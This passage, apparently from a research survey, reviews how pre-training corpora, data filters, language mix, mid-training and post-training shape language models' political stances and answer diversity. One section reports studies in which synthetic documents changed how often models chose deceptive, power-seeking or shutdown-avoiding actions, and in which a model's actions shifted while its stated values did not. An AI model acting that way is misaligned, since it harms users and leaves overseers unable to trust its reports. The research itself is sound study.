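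Correlation also doesn't measure whether a model leans as strongly as its corpus. A model that leaned exactly twice as far as its corpus on every issue would have a correlation of 1, even though it would under-represent the minority view each time. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association and don't claim that changing the data would change the models in proportion. Establishing that would require an experiment that changes the data.

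### Experiments that change the corpus

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pre-training of two early models, GPT-2, which continues a text, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. They used six corpora of similar size, containing left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or the discussion site Reddit. Before and after this training, they gave the models the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to calculate a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

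Extra training on left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. For RoBERTa, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. The exception was RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit text, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Feng and colleagues suggest that the other shifts were modest because a short extra round of training cannot easily undo what a model learned from a much larger corpus.

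Waight and colleagues ran a more closely controlled experiment with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had little Chinese in its original training data. They continued its pre-training on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. Each version then received the same English-language post-training. A judge compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the model trained without the extra documents.

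After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on the other two corpora also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Because the two kinds of news covered the same events, the difference between their effects is good evidence that official scripting has an effect beyond that of training on Chinese news. When the question was whether China is an autocracy, the answer from both the original model and the one trained on web text was yes. The answer from the model trained on scripted news was that China is not an autocracy but a democracy.

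These two experiments show that pre-training text can change a model's stance, but not what happens to the range of stances it expresses. The compass reduces a model to one point, and having a judge pick the more favourable of two answers doesn't show whether the model still gives critical ones. Neither experiment directly tested the corpus-matching argument by training models from scratch on, say, 80/20 and 50/50 mixtures of opinion and checking whether their answers split in the same proportions.

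Adding text at the end of pre-training may also give a misleading estimate of its effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents about compassion for animals. It raises the possibility that text a model learns last has an outsized influence, but also that the same text might have had more influence if the developers had mixed it in from the start.

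### Filters and the text they remove

Developers discard most of the web before training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most corpora. A filter for English kept 28 per cent of the text. The full set of rules behind RefinedWeb kept 13 per cent, and DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier, kept 2 per cent.

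A quality classifier usually scores a page by its resemblance to text that the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users link to. Lucy and colleagues tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites and found that several partly filtered by topic. With a classifier modelled on the one used for GPT-3, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed a third of the pages from home inspectors' websites. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth preserved 38 per cent of the pages from news correspondents' websites. Text from people in less prestigious occupations generally scored lower, though the relationship was weak. Unexpectedly, nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over those of organisations.

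Language filters had a geographical bias. One called CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because it misread local names as foreign words and partly because many of the pages used two languages. Another filter gave high scores to religious websites. Its top tenth of pages included 21 per cent of all pages about God and church, so a step meant only to select English could raise the share of religious text.

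Such filters could plausibly change a model's values, but the experiments that vary them have not measured this. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. Removing text that a classifier judged toxic made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at general tasks. Removing low-quality text improved their performance but made their output more toxic. Books were high in both quality and toxicity, so a strict toxicity filter may remove some serious writing. Longpre and colleagues tested the models on question answering and toxicity but did not ask them about contested values.

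Newer work has the same gap. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, select documents for diversity and report gains of about half a point on standard benchmarks. They measure diversity by how differently each document would change the model's parameters, which doesn't necessarily reflect differences of opinion. Mohri and colleagues found that, given enough passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted held-out text better after training on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. If that holds at full scale, developers with very large computing budgets will have less reason to filter. But the study measured prediction loss, so it doesn't show whether the unfiltered models expressed a wider range of views.

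Comparing existing corpora gives only a hint of filtering's effect, because they also differ in their sources and dates. Ceron and colleagues found that the less curated corpora, RefinedWeb and the Pile, leaned in the same direction as Olmo 3's corpora on all eight issues. The strength of the lean differed on some issues, most consistently on economic and foreign policy.

### The mix of languages

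The share of each language in a corpus could affect a model's values because opinion on the same question divides differently in different countries. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) gives the example of abortion, which is far less contentious in Denmark than in the United States, though some Danes oppose it. A model that learned Danish opinion from Danish text and American opinion from English text would be better able to represent both.

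However, opinions learned in one language can affect answers in others. In the Llama 2 experiment, training on scripted Chinese news also made answers in other languages more favourable to the Chinese government. Of the languages Waight and colleagues compared, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles, but it also appeared in English.

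Commercial models show a related pattern. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers into a common language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, judged which was more favourable to the government. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75 per cent of the time. On questions about other subjects, the split was about even. Messing, who worked on the study, later repeated the audits on newer models. Across 38 countries, the less free the press was, the more favourable the models' answers about the government were in the local language relative to English (the correlation with press freedom was −0.89).

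These audits fit the view that models learn different opinions from text in different languages, but developers also post-train their models differently in each language, and an external audit cannot separate the two causes. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the gap between two prompt languages on one political topic can narrow or reverse on another, so no language has a fixed lean. None of these studies compared national surveys with the answers of otherwise identical models trained on different language mixes, so it remains unsettled whether a larger share of Danish text would bring a model closer to Danish opinion.

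### Mid-training on chosen values

Developers can also write the text they want a model to learn from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied only what the corpus contained about AI. About 1 per cent of one version was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI behaves well under pressure, while another version had the same amount of text showing AIs behaving badly. They then asked the base models to choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about deception, power and avoiding shutdown.

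With ordinary data, the model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut this to 9 per cent, and the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent on questions that had no matching documents. The effect survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When a prompt then asked for helpful and harmless conduct, the model trained with the documents chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained without them. Adding the documents only in mid-training, the last tenth of base-model training, gave most of the benefit.

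Such a large effect from 1 per cent of the corpus can be consistent with the corpus-matching argument, because what matters is the share of text in the relevant context, and the team wrote about 2,800 documents for each question in the main set. The small effect of the documents about badly behaved AIs is harder to explain. There were just as many of them, yet they raised the rate of bad choices only from 45 to 51 per cent. If the model simply copied the proportions in its data, the rate should have risen much more.

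Tice and colleagues studied how an AI should act, a question on which they wanted one answer. A small amount of one-sided text turned a nearly even split into a lopsided one, and a developer could narrow a model's views on abortion or taxation in the same way. Balanced synthetic text might instead widen the range of views, but they did not test that.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that the effect of mid-training was easy to undo. They used models with up to 110 billion parameters, well above the usual size in this field, and an invented task in which a dispatcher chooses ships for trade routes. They mid-trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 examples in which the two principles lead to the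 same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite principle reduced those figures to 13 and 46 per cent. In conversation, the model trained on the charter still endorsed it about as often as before, so a questionnaire about its values would not have detected the change in its choices.

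### Model size

There is little evidence that larger models express a wider range of values, although they can learn more of what is in a corpus, including rare views. Feng and colleagues noticed that different sizes of the same model could have different political leanings, and guessed that larger models pick up subtler biases, but they did not test this. In the Chinese and English audits, the larger commercial model from each company showed the bigger gap between languages (88 against 69 per cent for two versions of Claude, and 84 per cent for GPT-4o against 73 per cent for GPT-3.5), but those models also differ in many ways other than size.

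Baines and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same mid-training documents. A model with 4 billion parameters showed no effect from up to 50 million tokens of them, while models with 12 billion or more changed their choices. This suggests that results from very small models may not apply to large ones. However, the study tested how readily a model acts on a principle in an invented task, and did not measure whether larger models give more varied answers to questions on which people disagree.

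## Does post-training narrow a model's values?

Post-trained models usually spread their answers to survey questions over fewer options than the base models they came from. Researchers have found this repeatedly since 2023, in models from several companies. They disagree about how much meaningful variety is lost. A base model's varied answers include a lot of nonsense, and one long chatbot answer can contain several views that a base model would have given in separate answers.

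### The first survey comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs their Pew questions. Four counted as base models, and the other five had further training to follow instructions or satisfy human raters. On the 0-to-1 alignment scale, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 with both liberals and people who call themselves very conservative. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative.

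Text-davinci-003 matched every ideological group less well than davinci did. The match fell least for liberals, so the model moved towards them only relative to other groups. Income shows the same pattern. The base model was closest to people earning under $30,000 and the post-trained model to people earning over $100,000, but the post-trained model matched both groups less well than the base model did.

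The scores fell because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, and no large group of voters is that united. Santurkar and colleagues then adjusted each group's answer distribution so that its most common answer dominated, and found that the model's answers converged on these exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates. A researcher who compared only the most common answers would have called the model highly representative of Democrats.

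AI21's post-trained model was an exception, scoring 0.80 with moderates against 0.81 for the base version. This suggests post-training need not narrow a model much. However, the companies had published little about their methods, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that AI21's "base" model may already have had some instruction training.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with mostly open models in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, the paper that defined the three kinds of pluralism. They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and averaged each model's probabilities for the option letters over five prompts. The table gives the results for the US public, whose answers had an entropy of 0.99. Each cell shows the base model first and the post-trained model second.

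| Model | Jensen-Shannon distance from US answers | Distance after shuffling | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, then Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 1.38 → 1.15 |
| LLaMA, then Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 1.38 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 1.20 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 | 1.19 → 0.51 |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 | 1.40 → 0.81 |
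| GPT-3 family | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 1.24 → 0.76 |

Every post-trained model's answers were further from the US public's than its base model's were, and the same was true for Japan and Germany. The GPT-3 row is the least reliable because OpenAI had not disclosed whether the second model came from the first. The entropy column shows that the base models did not match the public's spread of opinion well either, because their answers were more evenly spread than people's. The answers of every post-trained model except Alpaca were less evenly spread than people's.

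Entropy strongly affects these distances, so Sorensen and colleagues checked how much it could explain by itself. They shuffled each model's probabilities among the options, so a model that had given 80 per cent to "agree" might now give it to "disagree". Shuffling keeps the entropy the same but removes any connection between the probabilities and the question. The distances rose for every model, so the original answers carried some information about public opinion.

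However, the gap between base and post-trained models was at least as large after shuffling as before. For the larger Llama 2, it was 0.16 both times. The post-trained models' more concentrated answers are therefore enough to explain why they did worse, and this comparison gives no evidence that they contain less information about what the public thinks. Sorensen and colleagues more cautiously conclude only that entropy accounts for some of the similarity between models and people. Either way, a model that nearly always gives the same answer has a narrower default, even if it could report a lot about the alternatives.

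### Tests on newer models

Later models show the same pattern. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on seven datasets. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from human answers rose from 0.09 to 0.27 for both Gemma and Qwen, and from 0.11 to 0.16 for Llama. The post-trained version did worse in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn, which doesn't involve opinions. However, the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, and the researchers rescaled that half before comparing it with people's answers.

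Option letters are an indirect way to learn what a model would write, so *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used free-text interviews instead. Three pairs of base and post-trained models answered 59 Pew questions about the economy in the role of a survey participant. Another model then matched each reply to one of the four survey options. Most of the prompts named a group, such as Republicans or Protestants.

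| Model pair | Interviews: base | Interviews: post-trained | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The figures are total variation distances from the real survey, and a flat guess would score 0.27. In the interviews, the post-trained models did much worse than a flat guess, even at a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes token choice more random. The base models barely beat a flat guess on this measure but clearly beat it on Wasserstein distance, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options.

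When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the models to estimate the percentages directly, the post-trained versions did better in two of the three pairs, which agrees with the shuffling test. Post-training seems to reduce the range of opinions in what a model writes, while leaving its information about public opinion intact and sometimes making that information easier to extract.

Few studies compare base and post-trained models with more than about 30 billion parameters. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In each prompt, Ziaei described a real World Values Survey respondent from one of 12 countries and asked for that person's answer. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means they varied equally. The ratio was 1.22 for the base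 model and 0.71 for Meta's post-trained version, although both models matched the respondent's actual answer about half the time.

By this measure, which extreme answers can inflate, the base model's spread was 22 per cent greater than the human spread and the post-trained model's was 29 per cent smaller. That is only a small advantage for the base model, but of all the models tested, it also came closest to the human distributions. Newer post-trained models also had less spread than humans, including GPT-5.4-mini (0.65), Gemma 4 (0.69) and Qwen 3.5 (0.73). Ziaei did not compare these with their base models, so the scores can't show why their spread is narrow.

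Optimising for accurate predictions can narrow a model's answers further. When Ziaei trained one post-trained 70-billion-parameter model further on survey answers, it became the most accurate in the study, at 58 per cent, but its answers showed half the spread of human answers overall and only 11 per cent in Nigeria.

Post-training can change which answer a model ranks as most likely, as well as making its answers more predictable. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The post-trained models' most likely answers matched people's choices less often than the base models' did. If post-training had only made the models more predictable, their most likely answers would have matched at least as often. The gap between base and post-trained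 models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small.

The experiments by Binz and colleagues covered topics such as word recognition and reasoning, not values. People make systematic reasoning errors that developers want an assistant to avoid, so some of this departure from human behaviour is an improvement. The same group also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments, and found that it predicted behaviour in new experiments better than its base model did. Further training therefore doesn't have to make a model less like people, because the effect depends on what the training rewards.

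*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used tasks that did not involve opinions to measure how closely models' repeated answers followed target distributions. Instruction tuning raised the average total variation distance from the target by 0.15 in Llama 3.1, 0.26 in Mistral and 0.34 in Qwen2.5, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Additional pre-training on code did not have this effect, so extra training alone does not explain the increase. The base models also sampled poorly, and all of them failed when the target had five options. Some of the decline in models' match with public opinion may therefore come from a general difficulty with giving varied answers, which would also affect tasks such as simulating dice rolls.

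### One balanced answer in place of several committed ones

Lake and colleagues agree that post-trained models give less varied answers, but argue that little useful content is lost. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, sampling five answers to each. Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model presented both sides far more often, and its stance varied less across samples. In the terms of *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, the model had lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

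They also looked for useful material that the chat model had dropped. For 50 open-ended questions from online forums, they used GPT-4 to rate how much of each base model answer the chat model's answer covered, and how helpful the base model's answer was. The base model answers with the most material missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful. In one example, the base model had produced a block of formatted data instead of an answer, and losing that sort of variety does no harm.

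This is a good argument against treating every fall in diversity as a loss of perspectives, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The 50 questions include requests for time-management advice, and disagreement about that is hardly a conflict of values. The chat model's answers were also nearly four times as long as the base model's (552 words against 149), so they were more likely to cover whatever a base answer contained. Finally, a post-trained chatbot judged helpfulness, and it may rate forceful, one-sided answers as less helpful for the same reasons that post-training discourages them.

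Lake and colleagues' figures suggest that quality and variety are partly separable. The researchers also gave the base model instructions and three sample exchanges, without changing its weights. On the controversial questions, this raised its helpfulness from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the chat model. The overlap in wording between its answers rose from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the chat model. Prompting therefore produced about 70 per cent of the chat model's gain in helpfulness with about a third of its increase in overlap. However, word overlap is a crude measure, and the chat model's answers were longer, which made them more likely to share words.

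*Spectrum Tuning* separates valid variety from nonsense more directly. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks with many correct answers that a program could check. They sampled 100 answers per task and counted the different correct ones. Averaged over the three model families, the results were:

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task only | 5.8 | 11.7 |
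| Three example answers only | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

When the prompt contained only a description, fewer than a fifth of the base models' answers were valid, and the post-trained models did better. This supports Lake and colleagues, whose main comparison gave the base model no examples. When the prompt included examples, the base models produced about twice as many different correct answers as the post-trained ones. On 200 open-ended chat prompts, human judges also found that Gemma's base model, given examples, produced more distinct, acceptable answers than its post-trained model. Much of the variety lost in post-training was therefore usable, but these tasks did not test whether the lost answers expressed different values.

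*The Alignment Tax* (2026) makes a stronger claim, but on weaker evidence. It compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 (14 billion parameters), using ten answers from each to 200 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. After grouping answers with similar wording, it counted an average of 9.3 groups per question for the base model and 3.6 for the post-trained one. An inspection found the base model's answers meaningful, which suggests that the lost variety wasn't just gibberish. But the questions have true answers, so some of the extra groups may have been coherent but false. Others may have been the same answer in different words.

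### Whose views a balanced answer includes

Even if a post-trained model reliably presents "both sides", it may leave out most of the views that people hold. An answer needs only two perspectives to get Lake and colleagues' "both" label, so an answer about gun control could get it and still omit the view of people who support some restrictions and oppose others. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, the gun control question had six viewpoints. All eight chatbots covered well under half of the benchmark's viewpoints on average.

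A response can also get the label by balancing views that don't deserve equal weight. One of Lake and colleagues' controversial questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A response that gave each side equal weight would count towards Overton pluralism in their results, but *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines the Overton window as including only reasonable answers.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between how many viewpoints a response covered and how politically neutral it seemed. A cautious answer that commits to nothing may avoid offending most people without representing many of their views.

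Wu and Bodhwani note that the result also depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. They suggest letting the Overton window vary between groups, since no single list of reasonable views will satisfy everyone. Automatic judges may also fail to recognise an unfamiliar perspective, and researchers don't agree on what to ask them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites the judge's instructions for Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark to suit responses with several perspectives, and treats this as a separate setting from the original.

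Adding views also has drawbacks that a coverage score does not measure. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that including one group's perspective may lower another group's approval of the response, and that longer responses are harder to read.

A summary of what the base model would have said also can't include views that the base model lacks. Lake and colleagues acknowledge this as a crucial source of under-representation across cultures. Santurkar and colleagues found that both base and post-trained models poorly matched the views of some groups, including widowed people and those aged 65 or over. If a base model rarely expresses an elderly widow's view of social care, combining its answers won't add that view.

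Whether one balanced answer can replace a range of committed ones depends on what the user needs. Someone deciding how to vote on a local tax is probably better off with a fair account of the main positions than with one position drawn at random. A student preparing for a debate needs the strongest case for one side, which a balanced answer may not give in full. In the interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues, a balanced answer would have failed because real participants had to choose an option. Tests of a model's default answers do not measure whether it can take a position on request, as these last two uses require.

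### Similarity between different companies' models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that if one chatbot gives a narrow range of views, consulting several would help less than one might hope. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses per request from each model. They used embeddings to measure how similar the responses were. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical answers.

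In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. Most of the responses fell into two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found them overstated. Responses to the same request share a subject and a format whatever they say, but the original study's only reference point was the similarity of 0.11 between responses to unrelated requests, which makes 0.8 look very high. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less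 than the original comparison implied.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own test of the time metaphor on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with mixed results. The river appeared in 80 per cent of the responses, so the models did concentrate heavily on one idea. Weaving appeared in 14 per cent, and many less common metaphors also appeared, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. They add that nobody knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it nearly as often. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots.

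The "hivemind" results show how similar the models are, but not which stage of training made them similar. Jiang and colleagues say the cause is unclear and suggest shared data or training on other models' output. Most of their requests were also for creative writing, such as a metaphor for time, so the results show little about whether models agree on political or moral questions such as the death penalty.

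There is some evidence that models differ in useful ways on contested questions. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, the eight models' responses together represent considerably more views than any one model's, although nearly a third of the views are still missing.

### Is a match with public opinion worth having?

Most of the studies above treat distance from public opinion as a fault. This is plainly right when a model is simulating a survey, but it needs justification for a general-purpose chatbot.

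Sorensen and colleagues offer several reasons for wanting models to reflect a plurality of values. They say that standard preference training aims at the average person's preference and treats disagreement as noise, when it is information about what people want. They point to a long tradition in political thought that values the coexistence of competing views, and to evidence that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. They also cite research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many institutions rely on the same system and the same people lose out everywhere. This last point seems especially relevant to chatbots, because a popular model with a fixed stance would repeat it to millions of people, far more than a newspaper columnist who always takes the same side and is one voice among many.

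One argument against making models match public opinion is that public opinion includes prejudice. Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example of opinions that models should not match. They intend their scores for finding failures of representation, and warn developers against optimising for them. Public opinion is also not a neutral standard. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* observes that studies compare models with the midpoint of a political test or with a survey, but do not argue that either one is neutral. Opinion also changes. *Emulate or Estimate?* uses Pew answers from 2019 to assess models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025, so a model that matched more recent opinion would score worse.

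A further objection is that a chatbot can match the distribution of public opinion and still give each user a one-sided answer. Suppose the public splits 60 to 40 on a policy. A perfectly matched chatbot would argue for it to six users in ten and against it to the other four, chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that language models already give opinionated and inconsistent moral advice, and that this advice affects users' judgement. Matching public opinion would keep a chatbot from pushing the whole population in one direction, but it would do little for a person who wanted to think the question through.

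For advice on contested questions, describing a wide range of reasonable views fairly therefore seems a better default than giving one view chosen at random in proportion to its popularity. If post-training reliably taught models to do this, their weaker match with opinion polls would matter mainly to people who use them to simulate surveys. The low coverage scores suggest that post-training does not yet teach this reliably.

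## At which stage of post-training do values and variety change?

Two research teams tested models after each step of post-training, because comparing only the base model with the finished assistant can't show which step changed the answers. Bhatia and colleagues tracked which side the answers take, and Karouzos and colleagues tracked how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ. On prompts about contested values, both teams found that the largest change usually happened during supervised fine-tuning.

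### Supervised fine-tuning and stance

Bhatia and colleagues post-trained base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion) themselves, which let them change one factor at a time. They saved copies of each model during training, called checkpoints, and used their 550 questions to measure every checkpoint's stance distribution on each of the 11 topics.

They summarise a change with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the difference in a stance's probability between the start and end of a training stage:

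M(s) = v_end(s) − v_start(s)

If support for immigration goes from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is +0.15. The magnitudes for the three stances sum to zero, because a gain for one is a loss for the others. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before a stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. A low drift time means the change came early.

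The SFT comparison used two popular public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between people and a chatbot. Alpaca supplied about 47,000, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote by imitating 175 human-written examples. The table gives the drift magnitudes for the smaller Llama model as support / neutral / oppose. The last row is calculated from the published figures for all 11 topics.

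| Topic | After WildChat | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.30 / +0.73 / −0.43 | +0.15 / +0.10 / −0.25 |
| Death penalty | −0.17 / +0.48 / −0.31 | −0.07 / +0.04 / +0.04 |
| Immigration | −0.12 / +0.38 / −0.26 | +0.15 / +0.01 / −0.15 |
| Climate action | −0.03 / +0.25 / −0.21 | +0.10 / 0.00 / −0.10 |
| Average of 11 topics | −0.17 / +0.41 / −0.24 | +0.08 / +0.02 / −0.10 |

Training on WildChat made the model more neutral on every topic, reducing both support and opposition. On abortion, the probability of support fell by 0.30 and that of opposition by 0.43, which removed most of the base model's mix of the two. Training on Alpaca had a smaller effect and usually moved the model towards support.

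The changes were also fast. Nearly every drift time for WildChat was 0.09, the first of about 11 checkpoints, so the model may have settled into its new stance even earlier.

Bhatia and colleagues then searched both datasets for examples that resembled their test questions. About 63 per cent of the matches in WildChat were neutral, and about 62 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. This is expected, because SFT uses the same loss as pre-training and so trains the model to reproduce the proportions in its data. Those proportions now come from one chatbot's answers rather than from the web.

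The inheritance is easy to see in the sample answers. Asked whether abortion should be legal and free in all circumstances, the base model favoured allowing it in the first three months. The Alpaca-trained version simply said yes. The WildChat-trained version said it had no personal opinion, then set out arguments on both sides. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which disclaims opinions in the same way.

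That last answer is closer to Overton pluralism than the other two, so a drift towards neutral is not necessarily a loss, although some of the drift may consist of refusals. The drift figures show that two ordinary choices of SFT data can give the same base model quite different default stances. Which property of the data was responsible is unclear, because WildChat and Alpaca differ in size, in the kind of request they contain and in the model that wrote the answers.

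### Preference pairs with the same stance

Bhatia and colleagues next applied three preference-optimisation methods to the fine-tuned models: PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is related to DPO, but it scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference copy of the model. The researchers used two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of responses. UltraFeedback ranks responses by qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and HH-RLHF by helpfulness and harmlessness.

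The paper concludes that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". Readers can check this against the table, which compares the change in neutral answers during SFT on WildChat with the later change during training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | SFT | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
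| Climate action | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The conclusion that preference optimization has a minimal effect is well supported for abortion but not for climate action, where SimPO reversed almost all of the shift that SFT had caused and PPO reversed most of it. It would be safer to describe the effect as smaller than that of SFT.

To explain why the drift was small, Bhatia and colleagues measured the "value gap" between the stances of the chosen and rejected responses. Each response has three stance probabilities, and the gap is the straight-line distance between the two sets. The gap is 0 if both responses are fully neutral, and √2, or about 1.41, if one fully supports a policy and the other fully opposes it. In both datasets, most pairs had a gap close to 0. The responses often differed in style or tone while taking the same position.

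Preference pairs whose responses take similar stances contain little information about which stance to prefer. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so what they share largely cancels out. If both say that immigration benefits the economy but the chosen one says it more clearly, DPO trains the model to write more clearly, with little pressure to change its position on immigration.

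### Preference pairs with opposite stances

If the value gap is the explanation, widening it should produce larger drifts. Bhatia and colleagues collected 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from the two standard datasets. For each prompt, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it. For a prompt about how to handle violent criminals, for example, one response defends the death penalty and the other rejects it. They then trained one set of models with the supporting response always marked as preferred, and another set with the labels reversed.

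The table shows how far each model moved towards the rewarded stance, averaged over the 11 topics from the published results. Bhatia and colleagues' tables give identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models after SFT on Alpaca. This is presumably a copying error, so those figures appear only once here.

| Model after SFT | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3 billion), WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
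| | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion), WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama or Qwen, Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

DPO can change a model's stance when the two responses in each pair express different stances. On abortion, training on synthetic pairs moved the WildChat-trained Llama by 0.84 towards support or 0.90 towards opposition, depending only on which responses were labelled as preferred. The same model had barely moved on this topic with six times as many UltraFeedback pairs. Some of the extra drift may come from the choice of topics, because every synthetic pair concerns one of the tested topics, while UltraFeedback covers general requests.

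Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO amplifies stances the fine-tuned model already tends to take, and that the model only partly adopts others. Their results for Qwen fit this, but the WildChat-trained Llama moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support, even though opposition was rare after SFT. The evidence for this claim seems weaker than the evidence that the value gap matters.

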